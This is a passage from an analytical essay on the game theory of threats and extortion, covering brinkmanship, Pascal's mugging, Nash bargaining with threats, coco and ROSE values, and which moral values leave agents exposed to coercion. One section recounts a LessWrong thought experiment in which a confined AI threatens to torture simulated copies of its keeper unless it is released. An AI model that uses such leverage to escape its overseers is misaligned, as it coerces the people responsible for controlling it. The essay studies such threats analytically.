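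This reasoning fails if Bob knows how many steps there are. Alice would gain nothing by taking the last one, so Bob wouldn't pay to prevent it. She would then have no reason to take the one before it, and so on back to the first. Schwarz and Sonin avoid this problem by letting the aggressor take actions that each have a small chance of starting a war. Usually no war starts, so the aggressor can use the same threat again and may be able to extract everything the victim would give up to avoid a war. They use this result to argue that the United States gained so little political advantage from its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s because it couldn't carry out its enormous threat a little at a time.

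Threatening a large harm is also risky for the coercer, even one who hopes never to carry it out. *Brinkmanship*, a textbook chapter on the Cuban missile crisis, explains that a threat that works never has to be carried out, but threats can fail and the threatened act can happen by accident, so a sensible strategist uses the smallest threat that will work. If only a huge threat is available, the strategist can shrink it by making it uncertain. For Bob, a 10% chance of a harm he rates at 1,000 is as bad as a certain harm of 100. Alice's expected loss from carrying out the threat is also 90% lower than if the harm were certain.

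The chapter calls this deliberate loss of control "brinkmanship". In October 1962 President Kennedy's advisers voted 11 to 6 for a naval blockade of Cuba over an air strike. Stopping ships did little damage, but it created a risk of war that neither government fully controlled. The Soviet Presidium wanted to avoid a war, but it twice drafted orders letting its commander in Cuba use tactical nuclear weapons against an American invasion. It cancelled both orders without sending them.

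Larger harms usually take more resources to carry out, which can make threats of them less believable. Suppose Alice will lose a forfeit of 5 units if she backs down, and each unit she spends creates a harm that Bob rates at 40. She will carry out a threat that Bob rates at 160, because it uses only 4 units. She won't carry out one he rates at 400, because it uses 10 units and she would lose only 5 by backing down. If Bob knows all this, only the smaller threat works.

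The same problem arises with nuclear weapons. Some Cold War theorists thought that more terrible weapons made deterrence safer. According to the political scientist Zagare, structural deterrence theorists, most famously Kenneth Waltz, added the harm war would do to older theories that had explained peace by the balance of power alone. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* finds that a higher risk of nuclear escalation can either strengthen or weaken a defender's threat. The risk makes attacking more dangerous for the attacker, but it also makes fighting back more dangerous for the defender, who may then need stronger conventional forces to be willing to fight at all.

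Frightening the other side can also provoke it. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put American missiles in Europe where a Soviet attack could easily destroy them. The missiles would hurt the Soviet Union badly if the United States fired first but add little to its ability to strike back. Soviet leaders would therefore see being struck first as much worse than before, and striking first as about as good. In the invented numbers used earlier, if the value of being struck first falls from −100 to −200, the Soviet critical risk falls from 40% to 20%, so a Soviet attack becomes more likely. Alice runs the same risk if Bob is able to attack her. Threatening him with a larger harm makes him readier to do whatever might avoid it, which may include attacking her as well as conceding.

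### Pascal's mugging

If raising d lowers Bob's critical risk, a coercer might try to bring that risk close to zero just by naming an enormous harm. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

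The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the mugging works on anyone who multiplies probabilities by stakes and isn't completely certain of the lie. Solomonoff induction, a formal method of assigning probabilities, gives lower probabilities to hypotheses that take longer computer programs to describe. The stranger's number takes only a few symbols to write, so the method gives the story a probability that is tiny but far greater than one in 3↑↑↑↑3. The average loss from refusing is then astronomically greater than five dollars. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone should pay, but worried that an AI built to calculate this way would have no instinct to dismiss the stranger, and had no satisfactory solution.

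In the comments, one reader said that refusing was no more likely to kill the people than paying was, so p equals r and the two possibilities cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and that even a minute difference between p and r is enough when d is so large. A third said that a stranger with such powers would have every reason to exaggerate them, so the listener learns almost nothing from the size of the number. A fourth pointed out that if people learned that someone paid such demands, anyone could exploit that person by making up large numbers.

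In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Bostrom retells the story as a dialogue in which the mugger promises Pascal a huge but finite reward for his wallet, and Pascal hands it over. The mugger makes no threat, so the difficulty comes from multiplying small probabilities by vast stakes and would exist without threats.

One solution is to limit how bad any outcome can be. If Bob never rates anything worse than a loss of 1,000,000 units, a demand for 5 units gives him a critical risk of at least 5 in a million, and he can reasonably think that magic powers are less likely than that. There is also a mathematical reason to want a limit, because Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that for a broad class of agents with unbounded utility functions, the expected utility of every action is undefined. But a limit is unattractive to anyone who cares about others, because once the harm is close to the limit, Bob hardly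 cares whether Alice mistreats a billion more animals.

A second solution is to ignore very small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that they violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, but concedes that any definition of "small enough" is somewhat arbitrary. One defense is that averages are a good guide to gambles people face many times, whereas a one-in-a-trillion chance will probably never come up in anyone's lifetime. With a cutoff of one in a million, Bob can ignore the mugger no matter how large a number the mugger names. But someone who can raise Bob's estimate just above the cutoff can still exploit him.

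The economist Robin Hanson proposed a third solution, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. Very few people could ever decide the fate of N others, so the probability that any given person does so should shrink in proportion to N. The probability multiplied by the number of lives is then no longer enormous. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could lead people to dismiss claims of such power even when the evidence made them likely enough to take seriously.

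These solutions do little for Bob when a threat is plausible. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a mugger who makes no far-fetched claims and relies on realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect humanity's long-term future. Alice's threat is also plausible, because she has the animals and the means to mistreat them. Bob may think it 15% likely that she will, which is far above any sensible cutoff, and he rates the harm at 1,000, well below a limit of 1,000,000. Only a very low limit would help him. If he never rated any harm above 50 units, Alice could extract at most 25 with a threat he thought 50% likely, but he would then have to treat the worst cruelty imaginable as less important than losing his own 100 units.

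## How threats change a negotiated division

So far Alice has named a price and Bob has either paid or refused. If they negotiate instead, Bob can point out that carrying out the threat would hurt Alice too, and they may settle on a lower figure. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), the mathematician John Nash worked out what that figure should be by extending his earlier theory of bargaining to cases where each side chooses its threat.

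### Nash's model

Suppose Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide 100 units that neither can use without the other's consent. Each first commits to a threat, an action they must take if the talks fail. Then they bargain. If they agree, neither carries out their threat. If they don't, both do, and the result is called the threat point.

Let tA and tB be what Alice and Bob get at the threat point, and let M be the largest total they can reach by cooperating. Assume that payoffs are transferable, which means that either side can hand units to the other and that a unit is worth the same to both. The two will then agree to do whatever produces M, and they have only the shares to argue about. Agreement is worth M − tA − tB more than failure, and Nash's solution splits this surplus equally. Alice's share is

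tA + (M − tA − tB)/2 = (M + tA − tB)/2

and Bob's is (M − tA + tB)/2.

Nash derived the equal split from more basic conditions. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) list four in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. The agreement should waste nothing, treat the two sides alike if their situations are alike, stay the same if one side's utility is measured in different units, and stay the same if options the two wouldn't have chosen are removed. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to pick the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the threat point. If the gains add up to 10, equal gains have a product of 5 × 5 = 25, while gains of 6 and 4 have a product of 24.

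The condition about disappearing options is the hardest to defend, but another argument leads to the same result. If the two sides take turns making offers, and each rejection has a small chance of ending the talks for good, they immediately agree on a division close to Nash's.

If neither side threatens anything, tA and tB are both zero and each side gets 50. Now suppose Alice makes a binding threat to commit an act of cruelty that would cost her 5 units and that Bob would consider as bad as losing 45. Then tA is −5 and tB is −45, so Alice gets (100 − 5 + 45)/2 = 70 and Bob gets 30.

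The threat is worth the same to Alice if Bob already owns all 100 units. Without a threat, tA is 0 and tB is 100, so she gets nothing. With the threat, tA is −5 and tB is 55, so she gets 20. Bob would pay up to 45 to prevent the harm, and Alice, who has bound herself to the threat, would pay up to 5 to avoid carrying it out. The settlement of 20 is halfway between Alice receiving 45 and Alice paying 5.

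### When a threat pays

If carrying out a threat would hurt the coercer by c and the target by d, making the threat raises the coercer's share by (d − c)/2, so the coercer gains whenever d is greater than c. Alice gains without harming any animals because negotiations in this model always succeed, though real coercers sometimes carry out their threats.

This rule is stricter than the one for a take-it-or-leave-it demand, where a firmly committed coercer could gain even from a threat that, if carried out, would leave her 30 units worse off and Bob 20. In Nash's model, the same threat lowers her share by 5 units. She has committed to carrying out the threat if they don't agree, but not to a particular demand, so Bob can hold out for a better deal, knowing that she has more to lose than he does.

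The cost of a threat weakens Alice's position in the talks even though she never pays it. She does best with the threat that has the largest difference between d and c. If each unit spent on cruelty would cause a harm that Bob rates at 9, then each unit she threatens to spend raises her share by 4, and a threat to spend 12.5 units gets her all 100.

### When both sides threaten

Bob can make threats too. Suppose he can bind himself to wreck some of Alice's machinery if the talks fail. He would lose 10 units by doing this, and she would lose 30. If both make threats and the harms add together, tA is −35 and tB is −55. The table shows Alice's share of the 100 units in each case, and Bob gets the rest.

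| | Bob makes no threat | Bob threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 50 | 40 |
| Alice threatens | 70 | 60 |

Alice and Bob each do better by making a threat, whether or not the other makes one. If their threats were equally strong, they would be back to 50 each. Neither would have gained anything, but if negotiations broke down, both would be worse off than if they had simply got nothing, which is what a breakdown would have meant without the threats.

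Only the difference between tA and tB affects the shares, so Alice wants tA − tB to be as large as possible and Bob wants it to be as small as possible. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game, even though both would lose if the talks failed. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that there is a number δ such that Alice can guarantee a difference of at least δ and Bob can keep it to at most δ. If both choose their best threats, Alice gets (M + δ)/2 and Bob gets (M − δ)/2.

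An advantage of this kind can be hard to see when neither player can guarantee a payoff above zero. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe such a game, in which the players can get at most 3 in total. One player has a move that puts her exactly 1 ahead of her opponent whatever he does, so Nash's solution gives her 2 and him 1.

### The cooperative-competitive value

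Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, derive the same shares differently. They split every game into a part in which the players' interests coincide and a part in which they are opposed. If an outcome gives Alice a and Bob b, the shared part gives each of them (a + b)/2, and the opposed part gives Alice (a − b)/2 and Bob (b − a)/2. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the highest payoff available in the shared part plus that player's minimax payoff in the opposed part. Kalai and Kalai show that all the major theories of bargaining and arbitration with variable threats give this same answer for two players with transferable payoffs.

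*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example with two hot-dog sellers. There are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. One seller makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1, and they split the customers if they go to the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and make $300 and $100. They would make the most in total, $680, if the $3 seller went to the beach and the other went to the airport. The shared part is therefore worth $340 to each. In the contested part, each seller's best threat is to go to the beach, where the $3 seller would make $200 more than his rival. Half of that difference, $100, is added to his $340 and subtracted from hers, so the coco value is $440 for him and $240 for her. She makes only $80 at the airport, so he pays her $160 to go there.

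The sellers threaten only what they would do anyway, but the coco value also rewards threats that their makers would never want to carry out. Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from five axioms, one of which is that an extra strategy can't lower a player's value. They defend this by arguing that an arbiter shouldn't punish players for revealing more options, since these may raise the total. The ability to torment animals is also an extra option, though, and when Bob owns all 100 units, it raises Alice's value from 0 to 20.

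The coco value at least counts how much a threat would hurt the coercer, which some other solutions ignore. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) includes a solution that replaces tA and tB with each side's minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the other can hold it. In the case where Bob owns 100 units, Alice can hold him to 55, and he can't push her below 0, so she gets (100 + 0 − 55)/2 = 22.5. She would still get 22.5 if she would lose 200 units by carrying out the cruelty, although it would then make no sense for her to do so. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley noticed the same flaw in the standard way of measuring what a group of players can achieve, which did not distinguish threats that hurt only the target from threats that hurt both sides.

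### More than two parties

Cruelty to animals distresses everyone who cares about them, so a single threat can have many targets. Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman supplied the mathematics for this case in *Games of Threats* (2018). They assign each group of players a number that represents its threat power against everyone else, and the group made up of all the other players has the same number with the sign reversed. A player's value is an average of these numbers over all the groups that include the player. In *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), they apply this to ordinary games by setting each group's number to the largest lead in total payoff that it can guarantee over the rest. With two players, the result is Nash's solution.

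Suppose that Bob and Carol each own 100 units, and that each rates Alice's cruelty as a loss of 45. It would still cost her 5. With three players, Alice's value is the average of three numbers:

- Alone, she can leave the others in peace and be 200 behind them, or do the harm and be 5 + 55 + 55 = 115 behind. The better figure is −115.
- In a pair with Bob, against Carol, the harm would hurt Bob as much as Carol, so the pair does better without it and the lead is 0. The same is true of a pair with Carol.
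- All three together have 200.

The average is (−115 + 0 + 200)/3, or about 28. She got 20 when Bob was her only target, so a second target makes the same act of cruelty more valuable to her, though Bob and Carol each lose less than Bob did alone.

The 2017 paper applies the method to a regulator whose approval many people need before they can produce anything. Refusing would reduce everybody's payoff to zero, including the regulator's. The regulator's position is worth about 25% of the total output. With two regulators, the positions are together worth 42% if both must approve, but only 8.5% if either can approve alone, because people refused by one can go to the other. If a regulator who blocks a project for no good reason can expect a penalty equal to half the lost output, the position loses three quarters of its value.

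### Solutions that resist threats

A theory of bargaining can predict what people will do, guide an arbiter, or serve as a rule built into an AI system. When Nash's solution is used as a rule, anyone who expects others to follow it has a reason to invent new ways of hurting them. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, part of a 2022 LessWrong series by Diffractor, traces this incentive to the fight that sets the coco value. In that fight each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus its opponent's, so lowering the opponent's payoff counts as much as raising its own.

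The series then proposes the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It still divides the largest possible total, but it changes the fallback. Each side assumes that the other, if left to itself, will do what is best for itself rather than what is worst for its opponent. An imaginary coin toss then decides who moves first. The first mover picks an action and pays the other just enough to cooperate, and the second mover keeps what remains of the best total. Each side's ROSE value is the average of what it gets when it moves first and when it moves second.

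When only Alice can act and Bob can only pay her, Alice gets what she would get from the action she likes best, and Bob gets the rest of the total. The table shows what she gets from Bob's 100 units under both rules.

| What Alice can do | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Bob by 45, at a cost of 5 to herself | 20 | 0 |
| Harm Bob by 95, at a cost of 5 to herself | 45 | 0 |
| Harm Bob by 45, while making a profit of 3 | 24 | 3 |

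In the last row, Alice has a farm where cruelty is cheaper. Under the ROSE value, Bob compensates her for the 3 units she would give up by treating the animals well, but he pays nothing for the distress she could cause him. This is close to the distinction between an offer and a threat, and it requires knowing what she would gain from the farm but not her motives. She could still build a farm to get the payment if the farm would make a profit.

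The ROSE value is harsh on honest sellers. Suppose a baker has a loaf that he will throw away if nobody buys it, and a customer values it at $3. The coco value splits the $3 equally, but the ROSE value gives it all to the customer, who only has to offer a token payment because the baker has no better use for the loaf. The baker can recover the cost of his ingredients by agreeing on a price before he bakes, but he still makes no profit.

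The ROSE value gives Alice no reward for harm she can inflict regardless of what Bob does, but she can still gain if she can set up the harm in advance so that it depends on his actions. Suppose Bob can either keep his 100 units or hand over 60 of them. Alice can rig a device that will mistreat animals only if he keeps all 100, which would lower her payoff by 5 and his by 200. If she moves first, she rigs the device, his best reply is to hand over the 60 units, and she gets 60. If he moves first, he keeps everything, and she gains nothing by hurting him. Her ROSE value is the average of these two outcomes, 30, compared with 60 under the coco value. Making the harm ten times worse wouldn't raise her ROSE value, so she has less reason to look for the worst possible harm. No rule proposed so far fully rewards ordinary trade without also rewarding some threats.

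### Where the assumptions fail

Kuhn and colleagues point out that Nash's model relies on an umpire who enforces contracts and commitments, because threats in the model must be binding. Kohlberg and Neyman's 2021 paper shows how much the umpire matters. In a simplified version of their example, one player can either cooperate, which gives her 1 and her opponent 5, or wreck everything, which gives both 0. If she can't bind herself, he ignores her threat because carrying it out would leave her with 0 instead of 1, and she gets 1. If she can bind herself, she gets 3.

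Two people who meet repeatedly may not need an umpire to enforce threats, because backing down now can hurt a coercer later. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend Nash's reasoning to repeated games with contracts and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting. But they still assume contracts, and Bob also needs one to be sure that paying will protect the animals.

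The two sides must also know each other's preferences. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the 1950 paper on which the later model builds, Nash assumed that they did, and that they were equally skilled at bargaining. Bob has a reason to hide how much he cares, because each unit he takes off Alice's estimate of d saves him half a unit. If he convinces her that the cruelty would bother him less than it would cost her, the threat gains her nothing. Mistakes in her estimate can hurt them both. If she thinks he would lose 45 and demands 20 of his 100 units, but he would lose only 15, he is better off refusing. Kalai and Kalai have extended the solution to players with private information, as have Kohlberg and Neyman, but Kalai and Kalai could show how to achieve the best total only in some classes of such games.

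The equal split assumes that a unit is worth the same to both sides, however many they already have. Suppose there are no threats, Alice values every unit equally, and Bob's utility is the square root of what he gets. The product of their gains is then largest when Alice takes about 67 of the 100 units and Bob takes 33. Bob gets less because he is more anxious to avoid getting nothing. If the parties can't pay each other, the total may also shrink. Under Nash's solution, the hot-dog sellers would then toss a coin for the beach, and together they would make an average of $560 instead of $680.

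Bob's resources also limit what he can pay. If he rated the cruelty as a loss of 200, the formula would give Alice (100 − 5 + 200)/2 = 147.5 units, although only 100 are available. Nash's more general rule, which accounts for what the parties can pay, gives her all 100. She gets all 100 whenever the threat would hurt Bob by at least 100 more than it would hurt her.

The most important assumption for value-targeted threats is that Bob can put a price on animal suffering. Suppose he cares only about the total amount of suffering, and that spending 10 units on animals elsewhere would prevent as much of it as Alice threatens to cause. Her threat is then a loss of only 10 to him, however horrible it is, because he could offset the harm by spending that much. Nash's solution would give her 2.5 units. If he cares about these particular animals, or about not being the reason that anyone hurts them,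 spending elsewhere won't offset the harm, and his loss d may be far larger.

He may also refuse to weigh cruelty against resources at all. Alice could take this to mean that d is infinite, in which case she should demand everything, according to the formula. Or she could take it to mean that he will never give up resources to prevent cruelty, in which case she can only lose by threatening him. Nash's model can't represent someone who thinks an outcome is terrible but won't bargain over it, so it can't determine which interpretation Alice should accept.

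## Which values can be held hostage

Alice's threat works because Bob cares what happens to animals. If he cared only about his own warehouse, she would have to find a way to damage it. Some values may therefore leave their holders far more open to threats than other values would, and agents that care about others may lose out to agents that don't.

### The 2010 exchange

In February 2010, Stuart Armstrong described on LessWrong an AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of its keeper unless the keeper releases it. The computer engineer Wei Dai commented that this kind of extortion looked like a general problem for a friendly AI, meaning one with humane values, when dealing with an unfriendly AI that could threaten to torture simulated beings the friendly one cared about. Dai thought that nobody could do the same to a paperclip maximizer, the field's standard example of an AI with an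 alien goal, which wants only to maximize the number of paperclips.

Other contributors disagreed. One suggested threatening to melt paperclips into metal. Someone replied that making a paperclip and then melting it leaves the total unchanged, so a coercer would have to invade the paperclip maximizer's territory and melt existing paperclips, whereas it could create and torture simulated people at home. Another contributor answered that once a paperclip exists, the maximizer cares about it no matter why someone made it, just as people wouldn't accept cruel experiments on babies bred for that purpose.

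The comparison with babies is imperfect because a coercer who makes a new paperclip and demands payment not to melt it is making an offer, while one who breeds babies and demands payment not to hurt them is making a threat. If the maximizer refuses to pay and the coercer melts the new paperclip, there are as many paperclips as if the coercer had done nothing. If the coercer breeds babies and hurts them, the world is worse than if it had done nothing.

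The maximizer's reaction also depends on what it counts. If it counts the paperclips that exist at the end of the universe, it may not mind someone melting a few now, because it can reuse the metal. If it counts how long each paperclip exists, a coercer who makes a billion paperclips to hold as hostages benefits it. One contributor thought it should then feign panic, make token concessions and plead for more time. A coercer could have more leverage over a maximizer that counted a bent paperclip as less than a whole one but refused to let anyone melt it down, though the same contributor doubted that a simple paperclip counter would have this weakness.

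### How far a threat can push an agent

Dai's critics were right that a coercer can threaten any agent that has preferences. The coercer only needs to be able to choose between two outcomes, one of which the agent likes less, depending on what the agent does. A paperclip maximizer might trade a billion human lives for one paperclip, so a threat not to make a paperclip could influence it. A narrower version of Dai's claim still holds, which is that only some agents have values that let a coercer make them much worse off than they started while acting only within its own territory.

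Suppose a paperclip maximizer owns 100 units of resources and can turn each into 10 paperclips, so it expects to have 1,000. If nobody else makes paperclips, the worst outcome for the maximizer is that none exist. It can therefore lose at most 1,000 paperclips to a threat, and a coercer can harm it only by reaching them. Alice demands 10 units, so complying would mean 100 fewer paperclips. Even if she were certain to succeed in destroying all 1,000, the maximizer's critical risk would be 100/1,000, so it refuses unless it thinks she is more than 10% likely to try. If its defenses would stop four out of five raids, its critical risk rises to 50%.

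Now suppose Bob cares only about reducing animal suffering, and each of his 100 units spares 10 animals a life of pain, so he expects to spare 1,000. Alice can cancel all of that by breeding 1,000 animals in misery on her own land, where Bob's defenses make no difference. She can also breed more. If Bob gives her the 10 units she demands, he spares 100 fewer animals, so his critical risk is 1% if she threatens to breed 10,000 and 0.1% if she threatens to breed 100,000.

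The paperclip maximizer is slightly more vulnerable to threats if other people make paperclips too. A stationery firm that makes 300 for its own use could threaten to stop without needing access to the maximizer's territory. But the firm could deprive it of only those 300, and all coercers together could deprive it of only the paperclips that would otherwise have existed.

### Baselines and comparisons of utility

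Dai's critics also objected to the idea of a starting point. One wrote that the same proposal can be described as an offer to make 100 paperclips or a threat to make 900 fewer than one could. Dai answered that the obvious baseline was what would happen if each side went about its business without trying to influence the other. The critic replied that treating inaction as the default is a human intuition with no special place in decision theory. Dai admitted that he couldn't say why this baseline was right, except that it seemed obvious.

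*Factors of extortion scenarios* has the same difficulty with the "default option", a notion it calls vague. It suggests defining the default as what someone would do if they were only maximizing their own utility. But some countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A pure egoist wouldn't help by default, so on this definition the law extorts help from the egoist, even though the law makes the average person better off.

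Another contributor to the 2010 exchange imagined an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and offers to stop in exchange for a concession. Both sides gain from the deal if the AI enjoys torture, but the deal is extortion if the AI started the torture to get the concession. A reply added that the AI might have decided a billion years earlier to start enjoying torture so that it would have better blackmail material. Anyone applying the test would then have to look arbitrarily far into the past.

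These puzzles are serious for someone who wants to refuse all threats and accept all fair offers, and so has to tell the two apart. They matter much less for working out who is exposed. Bob doesn't need a baseline to compare his critical risk with the chance that Alice will act. The paperclip maximizer's possible loss is limited and Bob's is unlimited, whether Alice's proposal is called a threat or an offer.

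Dai had said that an unfriendly AI could push a friendly one much further below the baseline than the reverse, as if one side held 100 hostages and the other held one. The critic separately objected that nobody can compare the two agents' utilities, because there is no fixed exchange rate between them, and that each side just chooses its best available option. The critic thought it wasn't clear that having more hostages would help if the two sides would never meet again and felt no sympathy for each other.

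The critic was right that the scale of an agent's utilities is arbitrary. Multiplying them all by 1,000 changes none of the agent's choices, so comparing one agent's loss of 10,000 units with another's loss of 1,000 is meaningless. But a critical risk is the ratio of two losses to the same agent, so the scale cancels out. The maximizer's 10% and Bob's 0.1% are both probabilities, which can be compared directly. Nash's bargaining solution doesn't depend on the scale either, yet threats still change who gets what. The hostage comparison is also misleading because a side with 100 hostages has little leverage if the other side would give up almost nothing to save them.

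### Which values are exposed

A value can expose its holder to threats if the possible loss has no limit or if a coercer can cause that loss from anywhere. The table compares several kinds of agent on both points.

| What the agent cares about | Is there a limit to its loss? | Can a coercer cause the loss at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own survival | Yes, death | No |
| Its own wealth and comfort | Ruin, or whatever pain a captor can inflict | No |
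| Good things only, such as paperclips | Yes, a world without them | Only by withholding or destroying its own |
| Happiness minus suffering | No | Yes |
| Mainly suffering | No | Yes |
| Suffering, but only up to a limit | Yes | Yes, until the limit |
| Its own conduct | Depends on its duties | Only if it has a duty to protect others |

An agent can be easy to coerce even when its possible loss is limited. An agent that wants only to survive will hand over anything it doesn't need for survival. Suppose a robber threatens to kill it unless it gives up half its wealth, which would lower its chance of surviving by one percentage point. Its critical risk is only about 1%, so it will give in if it thinks refusing carries a greater chance of being killed than that. Its advantage over Bob is that a robber can threaten it only if he can reach it.

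The same is true of self-interest, although the possible loss is larger, since a captor can make a life worse than death. Some of Armstrong's readers said they wouldn't care if the AI tortured copies of them. Armstrong's AI responds by asking its keeper how sure they are that they aren't one of the copies, which turns a threat against others into a threat against the keeper.

Classical utilitarians add up all happiness and subtract all suffering, with no limit in either direction. How exposed they are to threats depends on R, the number of units that Bob would have to spend to make up for the suffering that Alice causes with one unit. He can make up for it by creating happiness or by preventing suffering elsewhere, whichever takes fewer units. In Nash's model, each unit that Alice threatens to spend raises her share by (R − 1)/2. If suffering and happiness take equal resources to produce,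 R is 1 and she gains nothing by threatening him. Nobody knows what R would be for a technologically advanced civilization, or therefore how exposed a classical utilitarian would be.

People with suffering-focused views give suffering more weight than happiness. If Bob counts each unit of suffering ten times as heavily, R is up to ten times as large, because he needs that much more happiness to make up for it. If he thinks no amount of happiness can make up for suffering, he can compensate only by preventing other suffering. That takes few resources while factory farms exist and a little money can improve many animals' lives. R rises as the suffering that is easiest to prevent runs out. In a world with almost no suffering left, he would have little other use for his resources and would give up nearly all of them to stop Alice, unless he expected her to spend them on more threats.

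A contributor to the 2010 exchange made a similar point. To counter the threat to simulated copies, the contributor proposed promising to create many more copies later and to give each one that refused a blissful life, so that refusing would look better on average. The contributor warned that this wouldn't work for negative utilitarians, who think torture is far worse than bliss is good, and recommended that they abandon their view.

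A limit on how bad someone considers any outcome protects them from threats most when things are already bad. Suppose Bob counts one shed of suffering animals as a loss of 50, the second as 25, and each further shed as half the one before. His total loss stays below 100 however many sheds exist. If there are already ten, an eleventh would add only about 0.05 to his loss, so Alice gains almost nothing by threatening to build one. But for the same reason, he would give up only about 0.1 to close one of the ten.

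Some moral views are about what people may do, not about which outcomes are best. If Bob's only concern is never to mistreat an animal himself, Alice's cruelty doesn't break his rule, so she can't coerce him by threatening it. If he also has a duty to protect animals, she can. He might also believe that it is wrong to give in to threats. That protects his resources, but it protects the animals only if Alice knows he won't give in and decides that carrying out the threat isn't worth the trouble. He also has to decide which proposals count as threats, which raises the puzzles about baselines again.

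### Adding up good and bad

Two people can agree about how good the best future would be and how bad cruelty is, yet differ greatly in how exposed they are to threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why in their Forethought essay, which considers how much value a future would still have, under different moral views, if people carried out some threats.

Many people think that value has an upper limit, so that once there is enough good in the world, more adds nothing. Suppose that limit is 100, and a future contains 1,000 units of good and 200 units of bad from carried-out threats. Someone who subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit gets 800, which is still above 100, so the future is as good as it can be. Someone who applies the limit to the good alone gets 100 and then subtracts 200, which leaves −100. A coercer who threatened to add the 200 units of bad would therefore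 have no leverage over the first person but strong leverage over the second.

The first person's total stays positive only if bad things don't weigh too heavily. If each unit of bad counts ten times as much as a unit of good, the total is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. The second person would do better if the bad were limited too. If it can't count for more than 100, the future is worth 100 − 100 = 0. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that on such a view, a large future would probably reach both limits and so be worth nothing overall at best. If the bad has no limit, or a much larger one, they expect it to outweigh the good.

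On views with no upper limit, the ratio R determines how much damage threats can do. If people spend a fraction f of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things, the future is worth 1 − f − f × R of its best possible value. With R at 1, threats must use a quarter of all resources to destroy half the value. With R at 9, 5% destroys half and 10% destroys all of it. These figures assume that everyone else spends their resources well, so they understate the loss.

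Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing value-destroying threats is worth a lot of effort, even when it requires sacrifices, because most of the views they considered are sensitive to such threats. They assume that threats will use up a small but meaningful share of future resources. If coercers almost never have to carry out their threats, the loss is much smaller, although the targets may still lose resources by giving in.

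### Does caring make an agent exploitable?

Dai worried that a humane AI would be at a disadvantage against an AI that nobody can extort by threatening to torture simulated beings. Moorhouse and MacAskill strengthen this worry by suggesting that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. The worry is also stronger if coercers pick whoever seems most vulnerable, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts. If that happens repeatedly, resources will move from agents that care about others to agents that don't.

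An agreement to ban threats might stop this, but the least exposed agents have the least reason to join. The same essay argues that most agents have an interest in making threats harder, because extortion causes more loss than gain overall. They have this interest only while they are unsure whether they will be coercers or targets. A paperclip maximizer with strong defenses could be fairly sure it would never be a target. The essay compares protection against extortion to a public good, such as a lighthouse, which everyone can use whether or not they paid for it. The most exposed agents would have to provide most of this protection.

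Caring about what happens on other people's territory also makes it possible to gain from trade with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a person can buy a caged bird and set it free. They also imagine one group that wants a pleasant, ordinary utopia and another that wants as much happiness as possible. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took all the other galaxies within reach, each would get nearly everything it wanted.

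The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example in which people who care about wild animals' suffering bargain with deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature. The animal advocates could ask to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add robots and simulated animals that feel nothing. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as getting everything they want, so each side would get 60 out of 100 for certain, compared with an average of 50 if they fought with an even chance of winning everything.

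These gains don't fully answer Dai. A paperclip maximizer can also pay other people to make paperclips, so it gets the benefits of trade without the same exposure. And the agents with the most to fear from threats may gain the least from trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains are especially unlikely between views on which each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, because each side then has its own best use for all the resources. Classical utilitarianism usually takes this form.

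Humane values may get more protection from allies than less widely shared values do. If Alice threatens something that many powerful agents care about, they may punish her, and if she cares about it a little herself, carrying out the threat will hurt her too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the possibility of retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare today. Most people dislike torture, so a humane AI might have many allies against a threat to torture people. Someone who cares about insects would have few allies against a threat to harm them, unless others objected to extortion itself. Bob could try to win allies by persuading people to care about animals, but the essay notes that spreading a value may also make it a more attractive target.

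It isn't clear whether having more targets helps Alice. In the earlier example with three players, Alice could extract more from Bob and Carol together than from Bob alone, assuming everyone could make binding agreements. Without such agreements, Bob and Carol may each hope that the other will pay. Each also risks paying for nothing, because Alice may mistreat the animals if the other refuses. This makes giving in less attractive to both.

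### Whether being exploitable counts against a value

Philosophers often treat some kinds of exploitability as a sign of a mistake. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A trader could charge them a small fee for each swap to a drink they prefer, until they had the drink they started with and less money.

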